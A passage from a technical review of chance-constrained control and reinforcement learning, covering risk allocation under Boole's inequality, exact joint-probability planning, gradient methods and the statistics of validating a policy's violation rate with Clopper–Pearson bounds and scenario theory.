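| Method | Without an obstacle | With an obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest of their three versions | 0.31 s | 0.35 s |
| Separate problem for each of the 125 settings | 1.40 s | 224 s |

The vehicle's model advances in steps of 0.1, so if the unit is seconds, even the fastest version is too slow to replan at every step. In addition to the cap on the total violation probability, the objective includes a penalty proportional to that probability. When Barbosa and Löfberg raised the penalty weight tenfold, the vehicle took a longer path around the obstacle. The study shows that optimising the shares online now takes much less computation, but it does not show how much the vehicle benefits,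 because they did not run the same controller with equal shares.

### What better shares cannot recover

Optimised shares must still sum to no more than the violation budget, so they cannot correct for Boole's inequality counting overlapping violations more than once. For constraints that must hold for every probability distribution close to the observed data, *On Approximations of Data-Driven Chance Constrained Programs over Wasserstein Balls* (2022) likewise finds that the split can be too cautious even with the best shares.

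Geng and Xie report that Chen and others found the same result for independent constraints, though in that case the loss from Boole's inequality itself is small. Ono and colleagues argue that the constraints in most practical problems are close to independent, because a collision at one step does not usually imply collisions at others.

The robot simulations of Janson and colleagues and of Frey and colleagues are evidence against this, because Boole's sum was many times too large even on low-risk paths. The sum is also too large in some recent test problems. *Optimization for One, Feasibility for Most* (2026) uses equal shares as one of its baselines and notes that Boole's bound is loose because the same noise affects every constraint.

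Finding the best shares can also be hard. *Distributionally Robust Joint Chance-Constrained Optimization for Networked Microgrids* (2021) notes that optimising the shares for a group of small power grids makes the problem nonconvex. It cites a proof by Xie, Ahmed and Jiang that the problem is strongly NP-hard, meaning it remains NP-hard even when all the numbers in it are small. The proof covers the general problem, so it is consistent with the convex method of Blackmore and Ono, which applies under conditions that make the problem easier.

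### Multipliers as an indirect allocation

Reinforcement learning can divide the budget without setting shares explicitly, by putting a price on each kind of violation. Suppose first that the designer has chosen the shares, and that training maximises

E[total reward] − Σ λᵢ( P(Vᵢ) − αᵢ ),

where Vᵢ is a violation of constraint i and λᵢ is its multiplier. The algorithm raises λᵢ while constraint i fails more often than its share allows, and lowers it when the constraint fails less often. If training finds the best policy, λᵢ equals the extra reward per unit of additional probability for that constraint.

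The multipliers therefore show how to improve the division. If λ is 20 for biomass and 5 for nitrate, moving 0.001 of probability from nitrate to biomass increases the reward by about 0.02 − 0.005 = 0.015. At the best division, the multipliers of all active constraints are equal.

When every violation carries the same penalty, as in the dynamic programming method for the Mars landing, the policy determines each constraint's share of the violation probability. Tech Briefs, in an account of this approach by Ono and Kuwata, calls risk allocation a key idea behind it, although the designer never chooses the shares.

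Unequal penalties change the division, so that constraints with lower penalties are violated more often. A designer may want this if breaking one limit does more damage than breaking another, but the joint constraint does not distinguish between violations.

This reasoning holds only if the penalty counts violations rather than growing with the size of the overshoot. Also, because training a neural network is a nonconvex problem, equal multipliers do not prove that the policy is optimal.

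Chance Constrained Policy Optimization also divides the risk indirectly, through its backoffs. It uses one backoff multiplier per limit, so its search can shift risk between the nitrate and biomass limits, but not freely from one step to another.

Nobody seems to have published a neural network policy trained with explicitly optimised shares. Mowbray and colleagues started from equal shares, and Pan and colleagues allowed each limit the full violation probability. One obstacle is computing time, because each new set of shares would require another round of training. Iterative risk allocation would also lose its guarantee that the cost never rises, since training does not reliably find the best policy for the given limits. Deciding which constraints are active is also difficult, because a policy trained with penalties stays near a tightened limit rather than exactly on it.

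An engineer could still use the main idea by simulating the trained policy, reducing the shares of checks that rarely fail, and retraining with the new backoffs. If only three of the lutein reactor's eighteen checks are active and the violation budget is 0.05, moving the unused probability to those three would raise each of their shares from 0.0028 to almost 0.017. With a standard deviation of 0.025 grams per litre, the biomass backoff would shrink by about 0.016 grams per litre under the normal formula and by 0.28 under Cantelli's. The smaller reduction is less than 1 per cent of the biomass limit and may not justify retraining, while the larger one is more than a tenth of the limit.

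## Can a policy meet the joint limit without splitting it?

A method has to work with the joint probability itself to avoid counting overlapping violations more than once. Wachi and colleagues call this "quite challenging" and note that most earlier work approximates the constraint instead. Petsagkourakis and colleagues' Chance Constrained Policy Optimization measures the joint probability, but only to adjust a few backoff multipliers between rounds of training. Two other approaches use it to choose actions. One is dynamic programming with a slightly larger state, and the other changes the policy's weights in a direction that makes safe runs more likely.

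### One extra bit in the state

Ordinary dynamic programming fails on the joint constraint because the best action can depend on whether the run has already broken a limit. Schmid and colleagues (2023) add this information to the state as a bit b, which starts at 1, drops to 0 at the first violation and stays there.

At the end of a six-step batch, b₆ is 1 if every check passed and 0 otherwise. Its average over all batches is therefore the joint probability:

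E[b₆] = P(X ≤ 0).

The constraint now concerns the expected value of one number at the last step, and dynamic programming can work backwards from there. Let cₜ be the ordinary cost at step t and λ a payment for finishing the run safely. The recursion is

J₆(x, b) = c₆(x) − λb

Jₜ(x, b) = min over actions u of { cₜ(x, u) + E[ Jₜ₊₁(x′, b′) ] },

where x′ is the random next state, and b′ equals b if x′ is within all the limits and 0 if it is not.

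The dynamic programming method of Ono and colleagues adds a penalty of λ for every unsafe step. The method of Schmid and colleagues adds λ only once to a run that becomes unsafe, however long the violation lasts. After that, only the ordinary cost matters, so the best actions for failed runs do not depend on λ and need to be computed only once. Schmid and colleagues found that this made their method slightly faster than the Boole version.

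As in Ono and colleagues' method, a search (here by bisection) narrows λ down to two nearby values, one whose policy may be too risky and one whose policy is safe enough. The optimum can be a mixture of these two policies, with one picked at random before each run and used for the whole run. Suppose the required probability of staying safe is 0.95, and the two policies are safe with probabilities 0.90 and 0.98. Picking the safer one with probability 0.625 gives exactly 0.95. If the riskier policy earns 1.08 and the safer one 1.00, the mixture earns 1.03. Mixing would also use up the risk left over in the Mars landing, where no single λ gave a risk of exactly 0.1 per cent.

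Before searching for λ, the method uses a separate recursion to compute the highest probability of safety that any policy can reach. If this is below the required probability, no policy satisfies the joint constraint.

### What the exact probability gains

Schmid and colleagues tested the method on a unicycle, a simplified vehicle that moves at constant speed and is controlled only by its heading. Random disturbances affect its motion, and the cost at each step is its squared distance from a central point. They divided the area into 50 × 50 cells and allowed eight headings. For both methods, they tuned λ until the true joint probability of safety was 0.9. The average cost was 7,260 with the exact method and 7,580 with Boole's inequality, a difference of 4 per cent.

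The difference comes from runs in which the vehicle has already entered the forbidden area. If every unsafe step is penalized, the vehicle leaves as fast as possible, but if it is penalized only once per run, it continues through the area because leaving early no longer reduces the penalty.

In a second test, the forbidden area covered the lowest-cost positions. Boole's inequality can cause a loss when a designer uses it to plan the policy and when they use it to judge how safe the finished policy is. This test separates the two losses. The table gives the cost of guaranteeing safety with a probability of only 0.1.

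| Probability used for planning | Probability used for judging safety | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Boole's sum | Boole's sum | 4,113 |
| Boole's sum | Joint probability | 3,330 |
| Joint probability | Joint probability | 1,522 |

Of the extra cost, 783 comes from judging the policy by Boole's sum and 1,808 from planning with it. An engineer who plans with the sum but tests the resulting policy by simulation would therefore avoid only 30 per cent of the extra cost here.

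Few operators would accept a safety probability of 0.1, and the loss is smaller when the required probability is higher. At 0.6, the exact method had a cost of 4,122 and the full Boole version 5,822, which is 41 per cent higher. The loss shrinks to zero as the required probability approaches 1, if some policy is safe with probability 1.

If no policy can meet the joint limit, planning with Boole's sum may not find the safest policy. Suppose that in a three-step task, policy A leaves its limits at the first step in 10 per cent of runs and stays outside, while policy B leaves them only at the last step, in 20 per cent of runs. A is safer, but Boole's sum is 0.3 for A and 0.2 for B because it counts each of A's failed runs three times. If their ordinary costs are equal, the Boole version ranks B above A for every positive λ.

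Schmid and colleagues also simulated a fishery that must keep its stock above 13 units for 100 steps with probability 0.75. The problem has no solution if Boole's sum is used to enforce that limit. When they instead tuned both methods to the true probability, the exact method caught 130.13 units of fish and the Boole version caught 121.69. Both policies deliberately overfish in some runs. The exact policy fishes harder early on and catches whatever remains once the stock has fallen below the limit. The Boole policy waits until near the end to crash the stock, because Boole's sum counts every step spent below the limit.

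### The incentive to give up on safety

This behaviour follows from the problem itself, which minimises the average cost of all runs, including failed ones. If failed runs have a low cost, the best policy makes runs fail as often as the constraint permits.

Schmid and colleagues (2026) illustrate this with a single decision between two actions. The first has a cost of 0 and always fails, while the second has a cost of 1 and succeeds half the time. The required probability of success is 0.25. A policy that always takes the second action succeeds in half of its runs, at an average cost of 1. A policy that takes it in only half of its runs succeeds in a quarter of them, at an average cost of 0.5, and is therefore optimal. Every successful run still has a cost of 1, so the lower average comes entirely from the runs in which the policy takes the first action.

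Whether this is acceptable depends on the consequences of a failure. An office that reaches 26 °C on a few summer days has saved some energy and can cool down again, but saving fuel does not make up for crashing an aircraft. If breaking the biomass limit in the lutein reactor increased the yield, and therefore the reward, the best policy with a 5 per cent budget would break it deliberately in up to 5 per cent of batches. If the plant has to discard those batches, their lutein should not count towards the reward.

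The remedy in the 2026 paper is to minimise the cost of safe runs only. Schmid and colleagues add a decision at the end of each run about whether it counts, because setting the cost of failed runs to zero would let the policy erase a high cost by making the run fail. A run that does not count adds nothing to the cost or to the required share of safe runs. A high-cost run can therefore finish safely without counting, and the policy gains nothing by making it fail. The state has to include the cost so far as well as the safety record, which makes the grid much larger.

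In the single-decision example, the remedy removes the advantage of giving up but leaves it tied with trying. Schmid and colleagues propose a further optimisation to pick the safest of the tied policies. As printed, it maximises the share of safe runs that count, which is a quarter for both policies, so the tie remains. The researchers found no noticeable ties in problems with more than a few steps.

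For the delivery robot, which had to succeed in 60 per cent of its runs, the remedy reduced the average cost of a successful run from 21.8 to 19.7. On the four maps of the main experiments, the saving ranged from 1 to 24 per cent. Under the standard policy, failed runs cost less than 1 on average, which means the robot hardly moved. Under the new policy they cost between 4 and 7, because most of them were real attempts. The average cost over all runs rose by 1 to 27 per cent, so the remedy is worthwhile only if the cost of failed runs doesn't matter.

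### Gradients of the joint probability

Dynamic programming needs the transition probabilities and a grid of states. A neural network policy can be trained without the grid if we can compute the gradient of the joint probability, which is the direction in which a small change in the network's weights raises that probability fastest. Chen, Subramanian and Paternain (2022) gave what they believe is the first explicit formula for this gradient in *Policy Gradients for Probabilistic Constrained Reinforcement Learning*.

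Let G be 1 if a run is safe and 0 otherwise, so that the joint probability is E[G]. Of the factors that make up a run's probability, only the policy's action probabilities depend on the weights. Differentiating E[G] therefore gives

∇P(X ≤ 0) = E[ G Σₜ ∇ log π(uₜ | xₜ) ],

where π(u | x) is the probability that the policy picks action u in state x. The transition probabilities have dropped out, so simulated runs are enough to estimate the gradient. After a safe run, the update makes every action of that run more likely. After an unsafe run, the safety term changes nothing.

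Learning is therefore slow if the first policy is almost never safe. It is also slow once the policy is almost always safe, because nearly every run then reinforces whatever actions it happened to contain, and these changes mostly cancel. The sum of the ∇ log π terms averages zero over all runs, so the gradient also equals

−E[ (1 − G) Σₜ ∇ log π(uₜ | xₜ) ],

in which only the violations count. At a violation probability of 0.001, only one run in a thousand carries any information in this form.

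The same authors' *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* reduces the problem by replacing G with two factors. The first is the safety bit, which records whether the run has been safe so far, and the second is an estimate of the probability that the run will stay safe from the next step on, given the present state and action. With this change, a run that fails at step five can still provide information about its earlier actions. The paper proves that the change lowers the variance, but the proof leaves out the ∇ log π terms, so the paper presents the result for the full gradient as an intuition.

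They also limit the reward gained by replacing Boole's sum with the joint constraint. If a policy keeps whole runs safe with probability 1 − α, it is safe in at least a share 1 − α of steps on average. Over n steps, Boole's version requires a share of 1 − α/n. Relaxing this share from 1 − α/n to 1 − α can raise the reward by at most λα(1 − 1/n), where λ is the rate at which reward rises as the requirement in the Boole version is loosened. The gain is therefore small for a small violation budget, unless λ is very large.

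During training, the multiplier on safety rises after an unsafe run and falls slightly after a safe one. The table shows how often the final policies were safe in simulation. The lunar lander had to keep its speed below a limit with probability 0.95. The other two tasks are navigation tests from Safety Gym, a standard benchmark.

| Training method | Lunar lander | Point robot | Car robot |
|---|---|---|---|
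| No constraint | 84.3% | 80.6% | 79.9% |
| Limit on expected cost | 89.0% | 89.4% | 89.4% |
| Joint gradient from whole runs | 93.3% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Joint gradient with partial credit | 95.3% | 94.3% | 99.1% |

The lander trained with a limit on expected cost missed its target, so either the limit was looser than Boole's inequality requires or training failed to meet it. In the navigation tests, the policies with a limit on expected cost were also trained with a different algorithm, DDPG, so the improvement may not be due to the joint constraint alone.

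The method's theoretical guarantee is weaker than the lander's 95.3 per cent might suggest. It ensures the required safety only on average over all the policies from training, so the final policy may fall short. It also assumes that training nearly finishes optimising the policy before each change to the multiplier, whereas in the experiments the policy took a single step each time.

### Actor-critic with a chance constraint

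If the model is differentiable, training can also calculate how a small change in an action alters later states. Peng and colleagues' 2020 method uses these derivatives. It measures safety by the joint probability but still uses Boole's sum to find the direction of improvement.

In each round, the algorithm simulates 8,192 runs and calculates the fraction that stay safe throughout. If this fraction meets the requirement, the update only increases the reward. Otherwise the update also reduces Boole's sum, with a weight proportional to the shortfall. The algorithm therefore stops reducing Boole's sum once the estimated probability of staying safe throughout is high enough, even if the sum is still above the violation budget.

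In the car-following test, which required safety in 90 per cent of runs, the results were as follows.

| Method | Safe runs | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Actor-critic with joint probability | 90.28% | 50.17 |
| Learning with Boole's sum, no model derivatives | 99.72% | 31.84 |
| Predictive control with Boole's sum | 99.41% | 43.50 |
| Fixed penalty, weight 20 | 100.00% | 43.07 |
| Fixed penalty, weight 10 | 0.18% | 196.10 |

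The second method earned 31.84, compared with 50.17 for Peng and colleagues' method. Most of that difference probably comes from better training, and about 7 points from using the permitted risk. Peng and colleagues attribute the second method's low reward to its caution, but the policy with a penalty weight of 20 was even safer and earned 43.07 using the same model derivatives as their method. Safety can also be sensitive to a fixed penalty weight, since halving the weight turned a policy that never failed into one that almost always did.

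When the requirement was 99.9 per cent, the new method reached 99.88 per cent, so its violation rate of 0.12 per cent was a fifth higher than the constraint allows. Peng and colleagues argue that such a small shortfall makes little difference and that fluctuations of up to 0.5 percentage points are inevitable. But a drop of 0.5 points below the requirement would raise violations to six times the permitted rate.

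### The penalty weight as a feedback controller

In *Model-based Chance-Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Separated Proportional-Integral Lagrangian*, Peng, Duan and colleagues (2021) treat choosing the weight on safety as a control problem. A controller adjusts the weight based on the measured joint probability, with a target of 1 − α.

A penalty method sets the weight in proportion to the current shortfall. The weight shrinks with the shortfall, so the policy settles below the target. A larger proportionality constant reduces this error but causes oscillation. A multiplier method adds up all past shortfalls instead, so the weight keeps rising until the policy reaches the target, but it can rise much too far. The proposed method uses a weighted sum of both.

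Overshooting is worse with a strict target. If the required probability is 0.999, the shortfall can be as large as 0.999, but the surplus cannot exceed 0.001. One round with a shortfall of 0.5 therefore takes 500 perfectly safe rounds to undo, during which the policy is too cautious. The method avoids this by pausing the running total while the shortfall is above 0.2 and slowing it between 0.05 and 0.2. In tests with unsafe initial policies, training without this rule produced policies that were 100 per cent safe but earned little reward.

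The method also no longer needs Boole's sum to find its update direction. It replaces the step function that marks a state as safe or unsafe with a smooth curve, multiplies the curve's values over all steps of a run, and differentiates the average of this product over runs. As the curve becomes steeper, this gradient approaches the gradient of the joint probability.

A steep curve again leaves few informative runs. In the car-following test, the curve falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 between about 4 and 12 millimetres below the minimum gap of 2 metres. Only runs with a gap in or near this range contribute much to the gradient.

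The method nevertheless met both the 90 and 99.9 per cent targets in that test, while penalty methods with two different constants missed both. The multiplier method largely met them, but it oscillated at 90 per cent and got less reward. Training reached the required safety at least five times faster with model derivatives than without them.

The paper describes the results as fairly insensitive to the settings. Across 13 combinations of settings with a target of 90 per cent, average safety ranged from 88.2 to 91.6 per cent, and it was below the target in six. An engineer would therefore have to aim somewhat above the required probability, or reject policies that fail a separate test.

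They also trained a policy for a real wheeled robot that had to keep its distance from a moving obstacle with probability 0.99. The robot avoided the obstacle in all five scenarios, including two in which the obstacle was deliberately moved into its path. Five scenarios are far too few to check a probability of 0.99, and they report that the robot kept the specified distance only "in most time".

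### Grids against samples

The exact method still needs a grid. For the lutein reactor, 50 values for each of the three concentrations would give 125,000 states before adding the bit, which is manageable. But the reward also depends on how abruptly the two settings change, so the state has to include their previous values. With 50 values for each of these five quantities, the grid would have more than 300 million states.

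The grid also introduces an error into the calculated safety probability. Schmid and colleagues (2026) show that the true probability falls short of the calculated one by at most an amount proportional to the cell width. A guarantee requires this error bound to be smaller than the violation budget. If a grid is just fine enough for a budget of 0.05, a budget of 0.001 needs cells 50 times narrower. With three concentrations, that means 125,000 times as many cells.

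Some planners avoid the full grid. *Vulcan* (Ayton and Williams, 2018) uses a Monte Carlo algorithm that applies a separate constraint to each history of states, and together these constraints guarantee the chance constraint. The algorithm solved a problem with more than 10¹³ states in three minutes, and its solutions in tests averaged a few per cent worse than the best possible. Lu and Yi use Bellman distributional certificates to address unknown transition probabilities, and their policy can also depend on a record of the run in addition to the current state.

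Gradient methods need no grid, but they become less reliable as violations become rarer. If each training round has 4,096 runs and the policy's violation probability is 0.001, a round averages about four violations, and one round in sixty contains none. Measured safety therefore fluctuates between rounds even if the policy stays the same, and the weight on safety fluctuates with it.

The 2026 paper compares dynamic programming and reinforcement learning on the four robot maps, with a required success rate of 60 per cent. Rewards for safety are hard to learn from because they arrive only at the end of a successful run. Schmid and colleagues therefore first trained the network to be as safe as possible from random starting points, then from the real starting point, and finally reduced the weight on safety until the success rate fell to about 60 per cent. The table gives the average cost of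 successful runs.

| Map | Standard constraint, dynamic programming | Safe runs only, dynamic programming | Safe runs only, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 16.38 | 16.23 | 15.30 |
| Simple with a slit | 16.23 | 14.31 | 16.30 |
| Zigzag | 13.30 | 12.63 | 14.45 |
| Balls | 9.21 | 7.04 | 9.31 |

Reinforcement learning did best on the simple map. On the other three, its successful runs had higher costs than those of the standard policy that the remedy was meant to improve on. On the map with a slit, the robot never learned to take the short cut through it, perhaps because training began with the safest possible policy. The reported averages imply that the learned policies succeeded in 63 to 66 per cent of runs, compared with 57 to 62 per cent for dynamic programming with the remedy, so a little of the extra cost may be due to the learned policies being safer.

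Training took 91 to 132 minutes per map, while dynamic programming took 80 to 110 seconds for each value of λ. Dynamic programming on a grid has an advantage on these maps because the robot's position has only two coordinates. Schmid and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning has solved problems with far more dimensions, for which a grid would be impossible.

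## How many test runs does it take to confirm that the limit is met?

Whatever the training method, the engineer has to test whether the finished policy meets the joint limit by simulating many independent runs and counting those that violate no constraint at any step.

The test must use the same version of the policy that will control the process. Mowbray and colleagues, for example, trained a policy that chooses its actions partly at random but tested a version that always takes the most probable action, so their results apply only to the version they tested.

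The measured fraction of clean runs can be misleading when violations are rare. Suppose the operator allows one bad batch in 1,000 but the policy spoils one in 500. The policy still has a 37 per cent chance of completing 500 test runs without a violation. The engineer therefore needs a lower bound on the probability of a clean run, one that accounts for chance in the test results.

### The Clopper–Pearson bound

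Let p be the true probability that a run is clean, and suppose that k of S independent runs break a limit. If p were known, the probability of seeing k or fewer failures would be

P(at most k failures) = Σ C(S, i) (1 − p)ⁱ pˢ⁻ⁱ, summed over i = 0, …, k,

where the exponent of p is S − i, and C(S, i) is the number of ways to choose which i runs fail. This probability increases with p. The Clopper–Pearson lower bound is the value of p at which it equals a chosen error level ε, such as 0.05. If the true p were any lower, a result this good would have a probability below ε.

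The bound can exceed the true p only if the test produces unusually few failures, which happens with probability at most ε. The confidence level is 1 − ε, so at 95 per cent confidence the procedure passes an unacceptable policy at most 5 per cent of the time. This does not mean that a policy that has passed is acceptable with probability 0.95.

With no failures, the sum has only one term, p to the power S. Setting it equal to ε gives

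lower bound = ε^(1/S).

Mowbray and colleagues required a probability of at least 0.999 that a batch violates no constraint, and tested their policy with 500 runs, all of them clean. The lower bound on that probability is then 0.994 at 95 per cent confidence and 0.991 at 99 per cent. They report the bound as 1.0, which is correct only when rounded to one decimal place. Their test cannot rule out violations in six to nine batches per 1,000, whereas they wanted at most one. The 500 clean runs give only 39 per cent confidence that the 0.999 requirement is met.

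Solving the formula for S gives the number of clean runs needed, ln ε / ln(1 − α) rounded up. This is roughly 3/α at 95 per cent confidence and 4.6/α at 99 per cent.

| Required probability of a clean run | Clean runs needed, 95% confidence | Clean runs needed, 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 59 | 90 |
| 0.99 | 299 | 459 |
| 0.999 | 2,995 | 4,603 |

These numbers are modest for a simulator but not for a plant. A batch under the lutein policy, which acts once every 24 hours, takes six days, so a single reactor would need 49 years to complete 2,995 batches.

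### How many failures a test can allow

A test with more runs can tolerate some failures. The table gives the lower bound after 1,000 runs.

| Failures in 1,000 runs | Lower bound, 95% confidence | Lower bound, 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9970 | 0.9954 |
| 1 | 0.9953 | 0.9934 |
| 2 | 0.9937 | 0.9916 |
| 3 | 0.9923 | 0.98999 |
| 4 | 0.9909 | 0.9884 |
| 5 | 0.9895 | 0.9869 |

For a target of 0.99, the policy may fail at most four times in 1,000 runs at 95 per cent confidence and at most twice at 99 per cent. With three failures, the lower confidence bound at 99 per cent is about 0.00001 below the target. Ten failures, an observed success rate of exactly 99 per cent, are far too many at either confidence level.

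A policy must therefore be considerably safer than the limit requires if it is to pass a short test reliably. One that fails in 0.5 per cent of runs, half the permitted rate, has only a 44 per cent chance of passing the 1,000-run test at 95 per cent confidence. With 10,000 runs, the test allows 83 failures, and the same policy passes almost every time. Running more simulations is usually a cheaper way to pass than using larger backoffs, which reduce the yield of every batch.

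Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, call the Clopper–Pearson method "wastefully conservative" because its actual confidence can be well above the stated level. They advise against it unless the user insists that the confidence never fall below that level. A safety test is a good reason to insist on this. The method is conservative because the number of failures is a whole number, so the test's actual error rate can rarely equal the allowed rate exactly. For instance, with a limit of four failures in 1,000 runs, a policy with a true success probability of 0.99 passes 2.9 per cent of the time, not the allowed 5 per cent. The textbook alternative, based on a normal approximation, gives an interval of zero width after a test without failures, so even ten clean runs would count as proof of perfect safety.

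### An error in the printed formula

Software usually computes the bound from the beta distribution, a distribution on the numbers between 0 and 1. As Brown and colleagues state for the two-sided interval, the lower end is a low quantile of a beta distribution whose parameters are the number of successes and the number of failures plus one. For a one-sided bound with error level ε, this gives

lower bound = ε quantile of Beta(S − k, k + 1) = 1 − [(1 − ε) quantile of Beta(k + 1, S − k)].

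The second form uses the failure probability, so the cautious choice is a high quantile. Petsagkourakis and colleagues print it with the ε quantile instead of the 1 − ε quantile, and Mowbray and colleagues repeat their formula. For small ε, the printed expression is an upper bound on the probability of a clean run, not a lower bound.

After 500 clean runs with ε = 0.01, the printed formula gives 0.99998, while the correct one gives 0.991. For a target of 0.99 and 1,000 runs, the correct test allows two failures. A test based on the printed formula would allow as many as 17, even though the observed success rate would then be 98.3 per cent, which is below the target.

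The published results suggest that the mistake is only in the printed formula, not in the calculations. In one benchmark of Mowbray and colleagues, 5.6 per cent of 500 runs stayed within all the limits, and the reported lower bound is 0.036. The correct formula gives this value at about 98 per cent confidence, whereas the printed one would give a number above 0.056 for any small ε. In their second case study, Petsagkourakis and colleagues adjusted the backoffs until the bound was close to 0.95, and measured a success rate of 97 per cent. With 1,000 runs and ε = 0.01, the correct bound for that rate is 0.955, and the printed formula gives 0.980. Anyone who implements the method from either paper will still need to correct the quantile first.

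### Keeping one policy out of many

The confidence level applies to a policy chosen before the test. Chance Constrained Policy Optimization instead tests a series of policies and keeps one partly because of its test result. Petsagkourakis and colleagues started with five sets of backoff multipliers and needed at most 13 further rounds, so a search could involve up to 18 policies.

Suppose that all 18 break a limit in just over 1 per cent of runs, so none meets a target of 0.99. In a 1,000-run test at 95 per cent confidence, each has a chance of almost 3 per cent of passing by luck, and the chance that at least one passes is about 40 per cent. At 99 per cent confidence, the chance that at least one passes is still nearly 5 per cent, about five times the stated error level of 1 per cent.

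The simplest remedy is to test the chosen policy again on runs that were not used in training or selection. Lu and Yi also validate their policies on fresh data. The original confidence level then applies, because the policy was fixed before these runs began. If the policy fails and the engineer adjusts it, the next test is a second attempt, and the error level has to cover both. With 0.025 for each attempt, a target of 0.999 requires 3,688 clean runs per test instead of 2,995.

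The other remedy is to correct for the number of candidates by using Boole's inequality to split the error level among tests as well. If each of m policies faces a test at error level ε/m, the probability that any unacceptable one passes is at most ε. This holds even when earlier results influence the choice of later candidates, provided that every test uses new runs and the engineer fixes the maximum m in advance. For 18 candidates and a total error of 0.05, confirming 0.999 takes 5,884 clean runs per candidate, less than twice the number needed when there is only one. But every candidate needs a test of that length, so a single fresh test at the end takes far fewer runs in total.

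### A search that aims at the target

The search can also end with a policy that has not passed the test. Petsagkourakis and colleagues minimise the squared difference between the lower bound and the required probability, so a bound slightly below the target scores as well as one equally far above it. Their search stops once the difference is at most 0.01 (a squared difference of 0.0001). For a target of 0.99, it could therefore stop at a bound of 0.98, which at 99 per cent confidence would admit a policy with nine failures in 1,000 runs. Their theorem requires the bound to reach the target, but the stopping rule does not check this.

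Mowbray and colleagues combine safety and reward in one score. Apart from a small deduction for variability, the score is the average reward multiplied by exp(−cU), where U is the squared difference between the bound and the target, and they set c to 1. This penalises a loss of safety only lightly. If the bound falls from 0.999 to 0.9, U is about 0.0098 and the score drops by only 1 per cent, so a policy that earned 2 per cent more reward at that lower level of safety would score higher. Their final policy had no failures in 500 runs, so the search did not make this trade, but the score would have allowed it.

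It would be safer to discard every policy whose bound is below the target and choose the one with the highest reward among the rest. The selected policy would still need a fresh test.

### Using the same runs for design and testing

Fresh runs may be unavailable when the data come from past batches of a real plant, but scenario theory can still bound the violation probability. A scenario is one random draw of everything uncertain in a run, such as the growth rate and starting concentrations. The designer finds a decision that respects the limits in all N scenarios, then counts how many of those scenarios determined it.

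Campi, Garatti and Ramponi (2018), in *A general scenario theory for non-convex optimization and decision making*, define a support sub-sample as a group of scenarios that leads to the same decision as the full set. If such a group has s members, then with confidence 1 − β the violation probability is at most

1 − [β / (N C(N, s))]^(1/(N − s)) for s < N.

If s = N, the bound is 1 and therefore uninformative. When s is small, most of the scenarios did not influence the decision, so they test it almost as well as fresh ones would. With N = 1,000 and β = one in a million, the bound is 5.4 per cent for s = 6 and 7.7 per cent for s = 11.

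Garatti and Campi (2024), in *Non-convex scenario optimization*, extend a tighter bound to nonconvex problems, which reduces the two figures to about 3.1 and 4.0 per cent. A test of 1,000 new runs with no violations would give 1.4 per cent at the same confidence, so an engineer with a fast simulator has little reason to skip a separate test.

Finding a small support sub-sample is the main difficulty. Campi and colleagues suggest removing one scenario at a time, solving the problem again, and leaving the scenario out if the solution stays the same, which means solving the problem N times. *Robustness certificates in data-driven non-convex optimization with additively-uncertain constraints* (2026) notes that in nonconvex problems the support can include scenarios in which the decision does not lie exactly on a limit, so checking only those in which it does is not enough. Even for convex problems,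 the software toolbox *Scen-Opt* (2026) treats counting the support scenarios as the hardest part of the calculation.

Petsagkourakis and colleagues recommend scenario theory for further analysis of a trained policy, but it is hard to apply to all the weights of a neural network. Almost every training run changes the weights a little, so removing any one run would probably produce a different policy. The support would then include nearly all the runs, and the bound would be useless. The theory looks more promising when the network is already fixed and the scenarios determine only a few numbers, such as the backoffs that Pan and colleagues adjust after training.

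### Making violations less rare

Rare-event sampling reduces the number of runs needed when violations are very unlikely. One version, importance sampling, simulates dangerous conditions more often than they occur. To correct for this, it weights each violation by the probability density of its conditions under the original distribution, divided by their density under the altered one.

In the lutein simulation, the maximum growth rate is normally distributed with mean 0.152 and standard deviation 0.0038 per hour. Suppose a policy breaks the biomass limit exactly when this rate exceeds 0.1637, which has a probability of about 0.001. Ordinary simulation would produce about one violation per 1,000 runs on average. If the engineer moves the mean to 0.1637, half the runs produce a violation, and the weighted average still estimates the original probability. In this example, importance sampling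 needs nearly 300 times fewer runs for the same precision.

Another version, called splitting, uses intermediate levels. The engineer first estimates how often biomass comes fairly close to its limit, then restarts copies of those runs with new random disturbances to see how many come closer still. Three stages with a probability of 0.1 each multiply to 0.001, and each stage needs far fewer runs than estimating 0.001 directly.

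Importance sampling requires some idea of how failures arise. If the engineer samples high growth rates but most violations come from an unusual nitrate yield, the estimate can look precise and still be much too low. The estimate also needs a different confidence bound, because the Clopper–Pearson formula assumes that every run counts equally, and these runs are weighted.

### The simulator behind the runs

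More runs reduce only sampling error. A million clean runs would give a lower bound of 0.999997 at 95 per cent confidence, but if the simulator draws growth rates from too narrow a range, the real reactor could still break a limit in one batch in ten. The bound applies only to the policy's performance on the simulator that generated the runs, including its assumptions about how each batch begins. Mowbray and colleagues warn that their policy will probably perform worse if a real batch starts from concentrations that the training distribution describes poorly. A test that draws its starting concentrations from that same distribution cannot detect this weakness.

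## What happens when the policy is trained on a model learned from data?

For many cultures, nobody has equations reliable enough to build a simulator. Mowbray and colleagues therefore learned their model of the lutein reactor from data, trained the policy on it, and tested the policy on a set of equations that stood in for the real reactor. They note that earlier studies often tested a policy on the same model used to train it, which in effect assumes the model is perfect. If it were, they add, one could ask why not use predictive control instead. As far as they knew, no earlier reinforcement learning method both met operating limits with high probability and allowed for errors in the model.

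### Simulating a batch from a learned model

Mowbray and colleagues used 32 training batches, each with a different plan for nitrate inflow and light, and spread the plans evenly over the permitted range. Each batch had six control steps, one per day, so a single real reactor would need 192 days to produce the same data.

Six properties of the culture vary randomly, including its maximum growth rate and the nitrate it needs to grow. Mowbray and colleagues call this 5 per cent uncertainty. The standard deviations they report are each 2.5 per cent of the mean, so the 5 per cent seems to mean two standard deviations.

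The Gaussian process for each concentration gives a normal distribution for the next day's value. If the model underestimates growth under strong light today because of model uncertainty, it will do so again tomorrow under the same conditions. The simplest way to simulate a batch would be to draw a value from the distribution, move to the new state and draw again independently at each step, but this would ignore the correlation between errors on different days.

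Mowbray and colleagues therefore make each simulated run consistent with itself.

1. Start from the 32-batch dataset and draw a starting state.
2. Let the policy choose an action, and draw the next state from the Gaussian processes.
3. Add this outcome to the dataset as if it were an exact observation, and update the predictions.
4. Repeat until harvest, then discard the additions before the next run.

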